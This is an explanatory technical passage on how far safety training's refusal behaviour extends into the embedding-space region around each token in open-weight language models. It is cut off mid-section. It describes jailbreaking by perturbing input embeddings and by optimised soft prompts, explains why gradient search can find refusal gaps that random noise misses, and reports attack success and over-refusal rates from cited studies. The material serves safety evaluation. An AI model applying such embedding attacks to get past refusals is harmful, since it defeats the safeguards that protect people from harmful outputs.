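# How much of a token's embedding neighborhood does safety training cover?

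## Tokens, embeddings and what safety training sees

Before a large language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed list of numbers that defines a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The token region consists of the surrounding points that are closer to this embedding than to any other token's. Developers use text to train models to refuse harmful requests, and text only ever produces the embeddings themselves. The question is whether models also refuse at other points in the region, and how far from the embedding they continue to do so.

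A language model computes with whatever input vector it receives, without rounding it to the nearest token. It may therefore behave differently at a point whose nearest token is "dog" than it does on the word itself. A standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, computes a continuous function of its inputs, so a small enough move away from the embedding of "dog" changes the probability of a refusal by as little as one likes, even if training never visited the new point. (Models that route each token to one of several expert subnetworks are an exception, since the routing can switch abruptly.) Continuity alone does not determine how small the move must be, so the points where the model behaves much as it does on "dog" could cover most of the region nearest to that token or only a small part of it.

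This matters in practice mainly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Someone running such a model can feed it any vectors, while the user of a chat website can only type.

### One sentence, step by step

Willison (2023), in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, ran the sentence "The dog eats the apples" through the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and got five tokens with the IDs 464, 3290, 25365, 262 and 22514. Every token except the first includes the space before the word. "The" at the start is token 464 and " the" in the middle is token 262, so the model receives two unrelated numbers for what a reader sees as the same word.

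Each ID is a row number in the embedding table, the matrix that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model reads row 3290 for token 3290, and does the same for the other four. These tables are large. The vocabulary in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 201,088 tokens, and Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean* gives 4,096 numbers per token for Meta's Llama 3. In the smallest model in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the table accounts for 302 million of about one billion parameters. The model learns these numbers through training on next-word prediction, which tends to put words with similar uses near each other, such as "dog" nearer to "cat" than to "chair".

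The five rows then go into the first transformer block, a layer that lets each position use information from earlier positions and then transforms each vector. (GPT-2 first adds a vector to each row that depends only on the row's position.) Each block passes its output to the next. The model doesn't use the ID numbers after the look-up.

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, write this as three functions, M(E(T(x))): T cuts the text x into tokens, E looks up their embeddings, and M is everything after that. For a prompt of n tokens and embeddings of d numbers, E produces a grid of n × d numbers, and M accepts any such grid, whether or not a text could have produced it. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n possible texts of length n. Because this number is finite, the grids those texts produce fill none of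 the volume of the continuous space of possible grids. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running models, says that a model can process vectors other than those of its vocabulary and that the program has an option for supplying them directly.

### Who does the decoding

When researchers write that a vector "decodes to the same token", they mean that the original token's row in the embedding table is still the nearest to that vector. An outside observer calculates this by measuring the vector's distance to every row. *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) added noise to the embeddings of input tokens, then converted each noisy vector to the nearest token in the vocabulary so that the researchers could interpret it. The model processed the noisy vectors without this conversion.

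After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an output table to get a score for each possible next token. Like the input embedding table, the output table has one vector per token. Some models use a single table for both input and output, which engineers call tying, while others learn two separate tables. Tying saves parameters, so it is common in small models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists tied tables for its dense models up to 4 billion parameters and untied ones at 8 billion. In the *Ministral 3* (2026) family, only the 3-billion-parameter model ties them. Among larger models, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep two tables.

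When a model has separate input and output tables, "nearest token" can mean nearest in either table, and the two can disagree badly. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared each token's input vector with its output vector in an untied version of the small model OLMo-1B. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was 0.012. It reached only 0.574 even after the best linear mapping from one table to the other. *Representational Capacity* (2026) likewise found the two vectors "largely orthogonal" in several untied models. A displaced vector enters the model on the input side, so straight-line (Euclidean) distance in the input table defines the token region.

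Measurements on a small tied model may not carry over to a large untied one. Lopardo and colleagues found that the shared table of the tied OLMo-1B is more similar to the output table of its untied counterpart (0.719 after linear mapping) than to the input table (0.525). They traced this to the output side's stronger influence on the table early in training. The spacing of the rows in a tied model, and with it the shape of the token regions, therefore depends more on the table's role in predicting tokens than on its role in representing input.

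### Refusal, and the points where models learn it

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request. It often consists of a statement ("I can't help with that") and a reason. After the main training run, developers train the model to refuse, usually in two stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, they collect requests together with the replies they want, refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for harmless ones. They then adjust the parameters to make each token of the desired reply more probable, given the request and the reply so far. Preference optimisation starts from two replies to the same request, a better and a worse one. Its most common lightweight form is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, and for each pair it reduces the quantity

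−log σ( β · [ log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the better reply (the refusal) and y⁻ is the worse one (the harmful answer). The model in training assigns probability p, and a frozen earlier copy assigns p₀. β is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reducing the quantity raises the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer, compared with the frozen copy.

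In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested models before and after each of the two stages on harmful requests in 60 languages, derived from HarmBench. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of them at the start, 1.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 2.0% after DPO. It refused 4.5% of closely matched harmless requests at the start, 14.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 5.3% after DPO. Olmo-3-7B's unsafe answers fell from 21.5% to 4.3% and then 2.9%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4% and fell only to 19.8% after DPO. Llama's score on a school mathematics test also dropped, from 84.0 to 68.5.

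A model can learn to refuse from a small amount of safety data. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 2% to 3% of the harmful requests in AdvBench after training that included 256 safety examples. The training method seems to affect how a model computes a refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared supervised training, training on written-out safety reasoning and preference optimisation in three models, and found that the computation differed by method, with the reasoning-based version the most distinct.

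A text request reaches the network only as rows of the embedding table. If fine-tuning also changes the table, the rows move a little, and the next example uses the moved rows. At any moment of training, a model with gpt-oss's vocabulary can therefore receive at most 201,088 different vectors from text. Neuwinger and colleagues built a training corpus of more than a million prompts in 44 languages, which contains many new sequences of rows but no points between rows. (Image inputs do not come from the table. Ministral 3, for example, has an image encoder and a further layer that projects the encoder's output into the language model's space.) The model may well refuse at other points of a token region too, but that would be generalisation, because text training never covers those points directly.

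Refusal does generalise, at least from text to text, but unevenly. In the experiments of Neuwinger and colleagues, safety improved almost as much in languages that were absent from the training data as in those that were present. However, Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the original English HarmBench requests and 13.7% when the requests were in other languages. On a second set of requests, simple rewording made all seven leading models tested fail more often. All of these tests use text, so every input is still made up of rows of the embedding table. The results give some reason to expect refusal to spread beyond its training examples, with gaps, but they do not settle how it behaves at points that are close to a token's embedding but are not in the table.

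### Three meanings of "cover"

A displacement is a vector that someone adds to a token's embedding before the model processes it. Asking whether safety training "covers" a token region means asking how displacements that stay inside the region affect refusal. This question can mean three things, and a two-dimensional map is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose every token is a dot on the map, with the token of interest at the centre. Its nearest neighbour is 2 units to the east, and its other neighbours are 6 units to the north, south and west. Each border lies halfway to a neighbour, so the token region is a rectangle that extends 1 unit east and 3 units in the other directions. The inner radius, half the distance to the nearest neighbour, is 1, so no displacement shorter than 1 unit can leave the region. Suppose also that the model refuses a certain harmful request everywhere in this rectangle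 except in a disc of radius 0.1 centred 0.6 units north of the token.

- The guaranteed radius is the largest displacement length up to which refusal holds in every direction. Here it is 0.5, where the disc begins.
- Random coverage is the share of random displacements of a stated length, inside the region, after which the model still refuses. At length 0.6 about 5% of directions hit the disc, so random coverage is 95%. At length 0.4 it is 100%, and at length 0.9, beyond the disc, it is 100% again.
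- Worst-case coverage asks whether refusal holds at every point of the region, including points that someone finds by optimisation. Here it does not.

A single region can thus have high random coverage and no worst-case coverage, and a figure for random coverage means little without the perturbation length. The gap between the two kinds of coverage widens with dimension. If the map had 4,096 dimensions and the hole kept its radius and distance, fewer than one random direction in 10^3000 would hit it. Random sampling would never find the hole, but a search guided by the model's gradients might.

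Such a search produces a soft prompt, a sequence of input vectors found by optimisation that need not equal any token's embedding. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) studied soft prompts as a danger specific to open-weight models. They wanted to find the model's worst behaviour, so they did not limit the size of the displacement. Such a result shows that bad points exist somewhere in the input space, but not whether any lie within a token region.

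Random coverage also protects less when attempts are repeated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of an unsafe answer, the chance of at least one in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. A prompt usually has many tokens, and an experimenter may displace all their embeddings at once. The prompt still decodes to the same text as long as every vector stays in its own token's region.

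### Scoring refusals and harmful answers

All three measures require someone to judge whether each reply is a refusal. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. Studies commonly allow several attempts per request and count the request as a success if any attempt succeeds.

Early studies scored replies by their wording. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes the common rule, which counts an attack as successful if the reply does not begin with a phrase from a list of refusals. The rule is easy to apply and reproduce, but a reply that it counts as a success may be nonsense. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues measured how far off such a rule can be. They translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, gave them to three models and scored the replies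 in several ways. Searching for refusal phrases gave 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while a second language model with a scoring rubric gave 4 (2.7%). For one of the models, the researchers read the replies themselves and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English.

The rubric comes from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The judge first decides whether the reply is a refusal, which scores zero. If it isn't, the judge rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as a success.

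Wording rules can also err in the other direction, by counting a harmful answer as a refusal because it contains a stock phrase of regret. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changes a model's probabilities over the first few tokens of its reply. Making a model without safety training start with a refusal phrase was enough to bring its safety close to that of a trained one. A crude judge reads these same opening words, so it would count a displacement that merely scrambles them as a broken refusal, even if nothing harmful followed. Common training methods tend to concentrate the change in the opening, but this is apparently not inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that in a model trained to assess the request before replying, the change spreads over the whole assessment.

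A third category of reply is useful for displaced inputs. Dubey and colleagues sort replies into safe, unsafe and degenerate, where degenerate replies are garbled, off topic or in another language without harmful content. A degenerate reply is not a refusal, so it lowers random coverage as defined above, but it is not a successful attack either. Studies can therefore overstate how robust refusal is if they report only attack success, or overstate the danger if they count only missing refusals.

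Any such figure also needs a baseline measured without displacement. Dubey and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests 20 times each as plain text, and obtained at least one unsafe answer for 8% of requests from Llama-3.1-8B, 56% from GLM-4-9B and 99% from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B therefore has hardly any refusal at the table rows that could extend to the region around them. More recent open-weight models mostly do better. Neuwinger and colleagues, taking a single reply per request, found unsafe answers to between 0% and 13% of the original English HarmBench requests. However, a low rate can come with many refusals of harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would score perfectly on all three kinds of coverage. GPT-OSS-20B gave no unsafe answers in that test but refused 31.8% of the matched harmless requests, a figure that may be somewhat too high because human raters thought some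 of those requests were not harmless.

Better judges still make mistakes. Mu compared six of them with human labels on 400 replies. The best agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly called 5.8% of failed attacks successful. These errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If a request counts as broken when the judge marks any of 20 attempts successful, and errors at that rate were independent, the judge would wrongly flag about 70% of the requests that the model had handled safely every time. The true figure should be lower, because clear refusals are easier to judge than the 5.8% average suggests. To catch such errors, Dubey and colleagues read every reply that their automatic judge had marked unsafe.

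## The shape and size of a token's region in theory

Both random and worst-case coverage depend on where a token's region ends. The embedding table alone determines the borders, so anyone with the table can calculate them without running the model. In thousands of dimensions, a region can end very close to the token in one direction and much further away in almost every other, so intuition from two or three dimensions is a poor guide.

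### Three rules for finding the nearest token

Let e_i be the embedding of token i, and x the vector to decode. The length of x is ‖x‖, and the dot product x·e_i is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Researchers use three rules:

- Under Euclidean distance, x decodes to the token with the smallest ‖x − e_i‖.
- Under cosine similarity, x decodes to the token with the largest x·e_i / (‖x‖ ‖e_i‖), which depends on directions and not on lengths.
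- Under the dot product, x decodes to the token with the largest x·e_i. A language model's output layer scores possible next tokens this way, and some models also add a constant for each token.

Three invented tokens in two dimensions are enough to make the rules disagree. Take the point x = (1, 0.5):

| Token | Embedding | Distance to x | Cosine with x | Dot product with x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
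| A | (1, 0) | **0.50** | 0.894 | 1.00 |
| B | (3, 1) | 2.06 | 0.990 | **3.50** |
| C | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.89 | **1.000** | 0.25 |

The point decodes to A by distance, to C by cosine and to B by dot product.

Cosine and dot-product regions are cones from the origin. If x lies in such a region, so does every positive multiple of x, because rescaling x does not change which token comes first. Under Euclidean distance, rescaling can change the nearest token. For example, shrinking x to a tenth of its length moves it to (0.1, 0.05), where the nearest embedding is C instead of A.

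The dot product favours long embeddings, so a short embedding may lie outside its own token's region. The dot product of A's embedding with itself is 1, but with B's it is 3, so A's embedding decodes to B. A still has a dot-product region, which includes the point (0, −1). This cannot happen under Euclidean distance, where every embedding is at distance 0 from itself. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez had to allow for it in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), when they searched for vectors that select a given token by dot product. Their algorithm starts from the token's own vector. Whenever another token scores higher, it reflects the current vector across the border between the two tokens and tries again.

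The Euclidean rule is the dot-product rule with a penalty for long embeddings. The squared distance ‖x − e_i‖² equals ‖x‖² − 2x·e_i + ‖e_i‖², and ‖x‖² is the same for every token, so the nearest token is the one with the largest x·e_i − ½‖e_i‖². If all embeddings have the same length, the penalty is also the same for every token, and the three rules pick the same token.

If two tokens' embeddings differ in length, their Euclidean and dot-product borders are parallel but separate. The Euclidean border passes through the midpoint between the embeddings, and the dot-product border passes through the origin. The gap between the two borders is |‖e_i‖² − ‖e_j‖²| / (2‖e_i − e_j‖). For A and B it is 2.0, almost the full distance of 2.2 between their embeddings. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the regions by Euclidean distance but measures how close a vector is to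 a border by the difference between the two highest token scores. When embeddings differ in length, a vector with a score difference of zero can still be well inside a Euclidean region.

### How far a displacement can go

Suppose someone adds a displacement z to the embedding of token i. The new vector is at distance ‖z‖ from e_i. Its distance from a rival token j is ‖z − d‖, where d = e_j − e_i is the step from one embedding to the other. The rival is nearer if

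‖z − d‖² < ‖z‖².

Expanding the left side gives ‖z‖² − 2 z·d + ‖d‖². The term ‖z‖² cancels, which leaves the exit condition:

2 z·(e_j − e_i) > ‖e_j − e_i‖².

Dividing by 2‖d‖ shows that the displacement z crosses to token j only if its component toward j is more than half the distance to j. The part of z perpendicular to that direction does not affect this comparison, however long it is.

The region's inner radius is half the distance to the nearest neighbour. The component of z in any direction is at most ‖z‖, so a displacement shorter than this radius cannot satisfy the condition for any token, but a slightly longer one aimed straight at the nearest neighbour does. A step at angle θ to the direction of token j reaches the border with j at length ‖d‖ / (2 cos θ). At 60 degrees this is twice the length of a direct step, and at 89 degrees it is about 57 times. At 90 degrees or more, the step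 never reaches that border.

Each rival contributes one flat border, and the region is everything on the near side of all these borders. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) carries out the same expansion for randomly generated prompts and concludes that the regions are convex polyhedra (shapes with flat faces and no dents), known as Voronoi cells. Because a region has no dents, once a displacement growing in a fixed direction leaves it, the displacement never re-enters. Refusal does not have to follow this pattern; on the earlier map, it failed inside the disc and resumed beyond it.

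### Why most regions should extend to infinity

The central token on the previous section's two-dimensional map had neighbours on all four sides, so its region was a closed rectangle. Without the northern neighbour, the region would extend north forever. Similarly, in any number of dimensions, a step in direction v never leaves token i's region if v·(e_j − e_i) ≤ 0 for every other token j, which means that no other embedding lies further in direction v than e_i.

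Such a direction exists exactly when e_i lies on the boundary of the convex hull of all the embeddings. The convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like a rubber band stretched around dots on paper. Voigt and Weis (2010), in *Polyhedral Voronoi Cells*, prove the equivalent statement that a region is bounded if and only if its point lies in the interior of the hull. *Beyond Uncertainty Sets* (2025) has a short proof that interior points have bounded regions. If the region is unbounded in direction v, then e_i has the largest value of v·e of all the embeddings, and therefore of all points in the hull. This puts e_i on a flat sheet that touches the hull from outside, so it can't be an interior point.

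The condition v·e_i ≥ v·e_j is also the dot-product rule, so a token's Euclidean region extends forever in exactly the directions where the token wins or ties by dot product. A token strictly inside the hull has no such direction, so it can never win by dot product. *Stolen Probability* (2020) described this limitation for the output layers of language models. In the example above, A's Euclidean region extends forever towards (0, −1), the direction in which A wins by dot product.

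Most of 128,000 tokens can be on the outside in 4,096 dimensions, although most would be inside in two, because there are so many directions that almost every token extends further than all others in at least one. A natural direction to try is the token's own. Suppose the coordinates of every embedding, measured from the average of the table, are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The dot product of an embedding with itself is then about 4,096, while its dot product with another embedding averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 64. For another token to extend as far, its dot product would have to be about 64 standard deviations above average, but the largest of 128,000 draws is usually only about 4.4 standard deviations above.

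Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, calculated how many random points can all pass this test at once. For normally distributed points and a 99% chance that every point passes, the limit is about 2,000 points in 50 dimensions, 14 million in 100 dimensions and 10^75 in 1,000 dimensions. By their formula, about 74 dimensions are enough for 128,000 points. A point that passes the test is a corner of the hull because a flat sheet separates it from all the others, as *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (2017) states explicitly. If all embeddings had exactly the same length, every one would certainly be a corner, because they would all lie on a sphere.

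Real embeddings are not independent random draws. Grechuk and colleagues caution that the number of coordinates can exceed the real dimension of the data. For example, points along a straight line are one-dimensional, however many coordinates describe them. Uneven spread alone is less of a problem for the hull argument, because stretching or squeezing the whole table along some directions does not change which tokens are corners, as long as the table keeps some width in every direction. A token very close to the average of the table is a more likely exception. Under the assumptions above, it would fail the test only if its distance from the average were about a fourteenth of the typical distance or less, so barely trained tokens are the obvious candidates.

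Trained models also provide some evidence. Grivas and colleagues looked for tokens that no vector can select by dot product. In an output layer without added constants, these are the tokens that are not corners of the hull. They found none in 7 language models and a few in 13 of 143 translation models, even though the tables had at most 1,024 dimensions. These are output tables, so the result supports the argument for input tables only by analogy.

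An unbounded region can still end in most directions. When regions are defined by dot product, the tokens divide all possible directions among them, so with 128,000 tokens the average share is 1/128,000 of the directions. Moving in a random direction from a typical token therefore eventually leads out of its region, though perhaps only after a long distance.

### Why a share of the volume means nothing by itself

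If a token's region is unbounded, its volume is infinite. The part where the model refuses and the part where it does not may both be infinite too, in which case dividing volumes can't give the share of the region where the model refuses. To get a number, one must first choose a probability measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each part of the region so that the weights add up to 1.

One way is to cut the space off at a boundary. In *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023) spread each token's probability over its region so that they could generate text with methods designed for continuous spaces. They first confined all the regions to a bounded set that contains every embedding, then weighted the points in each region by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that stops at the region's borders.

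The choice of cut-off can almost completely determine the answer. In a ball of 4,096 dimensions, all but about one part in 10^18 of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. If an experimenter draws displacements uniformly from a ball of radius 2, practically all of them will be between 1.98 and 2 long, so the result applies only to displacements of about that length.

Eshra and colleagues used no cut-off. They wanted to estimate how often a model produces rare bad behaviour, such as endless repetition, on randomly generated prompts. They drew vectors from a Gaussian distribution centred on the average of an embedding table, with a spread based on the table's own, and replaced each vector with its nearest token. The weight of a region is then the probability that its token comes up. Widening or narrowing the distribution changes these weights, but not which regions have nonzero weight.

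This suits their purpose but not the question of how well safety training covers a region, because a distribution centred on the average of the table may put very little weight near any particular token. Random coverage avoids the problem by fixing the length. For each length, an even spread over the directions that stay inside the region is a proper probability measure, whether or not the region is bounded. The results for different lengths can't be combined into one percentage in a neutral way, because the combination depends on how much weight each length gets.

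### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

The figures in this example are this reference's own calculations, not measurements, for an invented table of 128,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions. The token of interest has an embedding of length 1, and every other token is at distance 1 from it. A step straight towards any other token leaves the region once it is longer than 0.5, the inner radius.

Gaussian noise four times as long as the directed step essentially never leaves the region. The noise is an independent normal draw for each of the 4,096 coordinates, scaled so that the total length is about 2. The length hardly varies, because so many draws average out. Each coordinate has a standard deviation of 2/√4,096, or 1/32, and so does the component of the noise in the direction of any one rival. The noise crosses to that rival only if this component exceeds 0.5, which is 16 standard deviations.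 The probability is about 6 × 10^−58, and the probabilities for all the rivals add up to less than 10^−52.

More generally, noise of length s crosses to a given rival only if its component toward that rival is at least 32/s standard deviations. The chance that it crosses to at least one rival depends on how the rivals are arranged. The table below gives that chance for two arrangements. In the first, the rivals lie in independent random directions from the token. In the second, all the embeddings have length 1, so every rival lies partly in the same direction from the token, and noise that moves away from one tends to move away from the others.

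| Length of noise | Standard deviations needed | Chance of exit, independent directions | Chance of exit, all lengths 1 | Cosine with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.0 | below 10^−52 | below 10^−52 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 8.0 | below 10^−10 | below 10^−10 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.16 |
| 7 | 4.6 | 27% | 9% | 0.14 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 98% | 38% | 0.12 |

Random noise rarely leaves the token's region until its length is near 7, which is 14 times the inner radius. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction of any given rival, and the exit distance, ‖d‖ / (2 cos θ), grows as the cosine shrinks. Even the best-aligned of 128,000 rivals usually has a cosine of only about 0.07 with the noise, so the exit distance is roughly 0.5 / 0.07, or 7.

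With independent directions, the rivals surround the token and its region is bounded, whereas if all lengths are 1, the token is a corner of the hull and its region is unbounded. This difference matters little for noise of moderate length, which leaves the region at broadly similar lengths in both cases.

Davis, Roos and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design Space of Continuous Diffusion Language Models*, derive a general formula for the chance that noise makes one token nearer than another. They study models that generate text by gradually turning noise into embeddings, where mistaking one token for another garbles the output. They don't calculate the chance that at least one rival is nearer, because the comparisons are not independent. Adding up the separate chances still gives an upper limit, which is why the figures for lengths 2 and 4 hold in both arrangements.

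The results are sensitive to the distances in the table. Davis and colleagues point out that embeddings of length 1 in independent random directions are nearly at right angles to each other, which puts them about 1.41 apart instead of 1. The noise must then reach a length of about 14 before half of the noisy vectors leave the region. A single close neighbour makes leaving easier. If one rival were at distance 0.1, noise of length 2 would cross to it about 5% of the time, because crossing would take only 1.6 standard deviations. For a real token, the result depends on the distances to its nearest few neighbours, which have to be measured.

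The last column of the table shows how much the vector has changed. Random noise is almost at right angles to the original embedding, so adding noise of length 2 to an embedding of length 1 gives a vector of length √5. Its cosine with the original is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees. Noise makes up four fifths of its squared length. With noise of length 6, the angle is about 81 degrees, yet more than 99% of such vectors still decode to the original token. Decoding to the original token shows only that no other token is nearer, so it is weak evidence that the model receives anything like the original input.

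### From one token to a whole prompt

A prompt keeps its text as long as each vector stays in its own token's region. Amini and colleagues therefore define the region of a whole sequence as the Cartesian product of the individual regions, which is the set of all combinations of one point from each.

The inner radius of this product is the smallest inner radius of any token in the prompt, since moving one vector across the border of its region is enough to change the text. But the prompt as a whole can move much further without its text changing. Suppose each of 100 tokens resembles the one in the example and receives noise of length 2. The prompt's total displacement is then 2 × √100 = 20, which is 40 times the inner radius, yet the chance that any token changes is still negligible.

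The longer the prompt, the more likely it is that at least one token leaves its region. With noise of length 6 and independent directions, a single token leaves its region 0.6% of the time. If the noise is also independent from token to token, at least one token in a prompt of 100 leaves its region about 46% of the time. An experimenter who wants to keep the text unchanged must therefore use shorter noise for long prompts, or check every position and discard the failures.

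If the noise at each position is independent, the probability that a sequence survives is the product of the probabilities for its tokens. Eshra and colleagues use a single random draw to determine the vectors at all positions, so multiplying the separate probabilities would give the wrong answer for their method. They also note that different token sequences can decode to the same text. For instance, a tokenizer that normally produces one token for a word may also have tokens for its two halves. The full set of vector sequences that decode to a given text is then a union of several products of token regions, some with different numbers of vectors.

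Because the region is a product, changes to the text can be checked position by position. Refusal can't be checked this way, because the model computes its reply from all the vectors together. It might refuse when any single token is displaced but comply when every token is displaced by the same amount. Tests on one token at a time therefore cannot establish worst-case coverage for a prompt.

### What the first normalisation layer does

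In most current language models, the first operation on an embedding is a normalisation, which brings vectors of different lengths to a common scale. The usual version, RMSNorm, computes

x ↦ g ∘ x / √(‖x‖²/d + ε).

Here d is the number of dimensions, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The vector g holds a learned scaling factor for each coordinate, and ∘ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Apart from the effect of ε, which matters only for very short vectors, the result depends on the direction of x but not its length. Before multiplication by g, every output has length √d. GPT-2 uses an older version, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. A displacement that adds the same number to every coordinate therefore has no effect on its output.

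The result goes to the first attention layer, the part of the block that lets each position use information from other positions. This layer and the Euclidean rule can treat the same vector very differently. In the two-dimensional example, the point (1, 0.5) is nearest to A, so an observer would decode it as A. But it has the same direction as C, so the two are identical after RMSNorm (ignoring ε), and the attention layer receives the same input for this point as for C.

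When the noise is twice as long as the embedding, normalisation divides the whole vector by an extra factor of √5, so the part that comes from the original token falls to 45% of its usual strength and the rest is noise. Attention compares two positions by multiplying a vector computed from each. If both carry such noise, the part of the comparison that comes from the original tokens falls to about 20% of its usual size, before the learned scaling factors and later steps change it further. These percentages do not predict whether the model still refuses, because its learned weights may suppress much of the noise or amplify it.

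The length of x still affects later layers. A transformer block adds the output of its attention layer to the original, unnormalised x, so the sum includes the full embedding and all of the noise. A longer x makes the attention layer's output a smaller part of this sum, which is then normalised before the next layer. Two vectors with the same direction but different lengths can therefore lead to different replies, even though they give the first attention layer identical inputs. Some models are designed differently. OLMo 2, for example, normalises the output of each attention layer instead of its input, so its first attention layer receives the embedding at its original length.

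Where normalisation does come first, doubling both e_i and z leaves its output unchanged. The effect on the attention layer is therefore best measured by relative length, the length of the displacement divided by that of the token's own embedding. To judge whether the displacement crosses the region's border, it is more useful to compare its length with the distances to the nearest other token embeddings. A displacement of relative length 2 may fall well outside one token's region and stay deep inside another's, even though it turns both embeddings by the same angle.

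## Measurements of real embedding tables

In the input embedding tables of current models, most pairs of token embeddings are nearly at right angles, as random vectors would be, but most tokens have a few closer neighbours. The distance from a token to the edge of its region therefore depends on whether the displacement is toward one of those neighbours or in a random direction.

### Distances between tokens in current models

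In *LLaCO*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the input tables of eight models while designing a system that generates text by gradually removing noise from embeddings. For each model, they drew 4,096 tokens at random and calculated the cosine between each one and every other token. They excluded special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, and rows that no token uses.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average cosine between two token embeddings is 0.016, and 99.9% of pairs are within six degrees of a right angle. However, a typical token has a cosine of 0.32 with its nearest neighbour, and tokens have an average of 1.8 neighbours with a cosine above 0.3. That average is 0.4 in Qwen3-8B and 12.3 in Moonlight-16B-A3B.

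These figures are angles, but they set a minimum for the inner radius, which is half the distance from a token to its nearest rival. Suppose a token has length n, and its nearest neighbour by angle has cosine a with it, where a is not negative. Any rival at that angle lies on a line from the origin, and the shortest distance from the token to that line is n√(1 − a²). Rivals at wider angles can't be nearer. As a fraction of n, the inner radius is therefore at least ½√(1 − a²), whatever the lengths of the other embeddings. If all embeddings have the same length, it is exactly √((1 − a)/2). The last three columns of the table apply these formulas to the measured cosines.

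| Model | Mean cosine of two tokens | Median cosine with nearest neighbour | Minimum inner radius, typical token | Inner radius if lengths are equal, typical token | Minimum inner radius for 99% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.016 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B | 0.027 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
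| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0.030 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

The exit condition implies that a displacement shorter than 0.47 times the embedding's length cannot take a typical Llama token to another ordinary token, whatever its direction. If the two embeddings have equal length, a displacement directly toward the nearest neighbour crosses the border between them at 0.58 times that length.

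A small share of tokens may have much less room around them. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. It plots the distances between vocabulary vectors in five models. The Euclidean distances range down to zero for Llama and OLMo, but concentrate around a typical value for Pythia and OPT. If the input tables of Llama models contain such near-duplicates, those tokens have an inner radius close to zero, and even a very small step in the wrong direction changes the token.

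Fine-tuning seems to leave the spacing almost unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a version of Qwen3's 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning. Its mean cosine is 0.0173, against 0.0172 for Qwen3-8B, and its median nearest-neighbour cosine is 0.213, against 0.212. Safety training is also fine-tuning, so it probably changes what a model does inside the regions far more than their borders.

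Results for one model are a less reliable guide to larger models in the same family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) took the same 20,000 tokens from several models, calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, and checked whether pairs close in one model were also close in another. Among three Llama 3 models with separate input and output tables (8, 11 and 70 billion parameters), the output tables agreed closely but the input tables did not. Two tokens that are neighbors in the 8-billion-parameter model's input table may therefore be far apart in the 70-billion-parameter model's.

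### Adding noise to a real table

Jia and colleagues also tested directly how much random noise a token's embedding can tolerate. They used the input embedding table of Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. They ran 524,288 trials, using 128 noise vectors for each of 4,096 tokens, and ranked 130,068 tokens by their cosine with the noisy vector.

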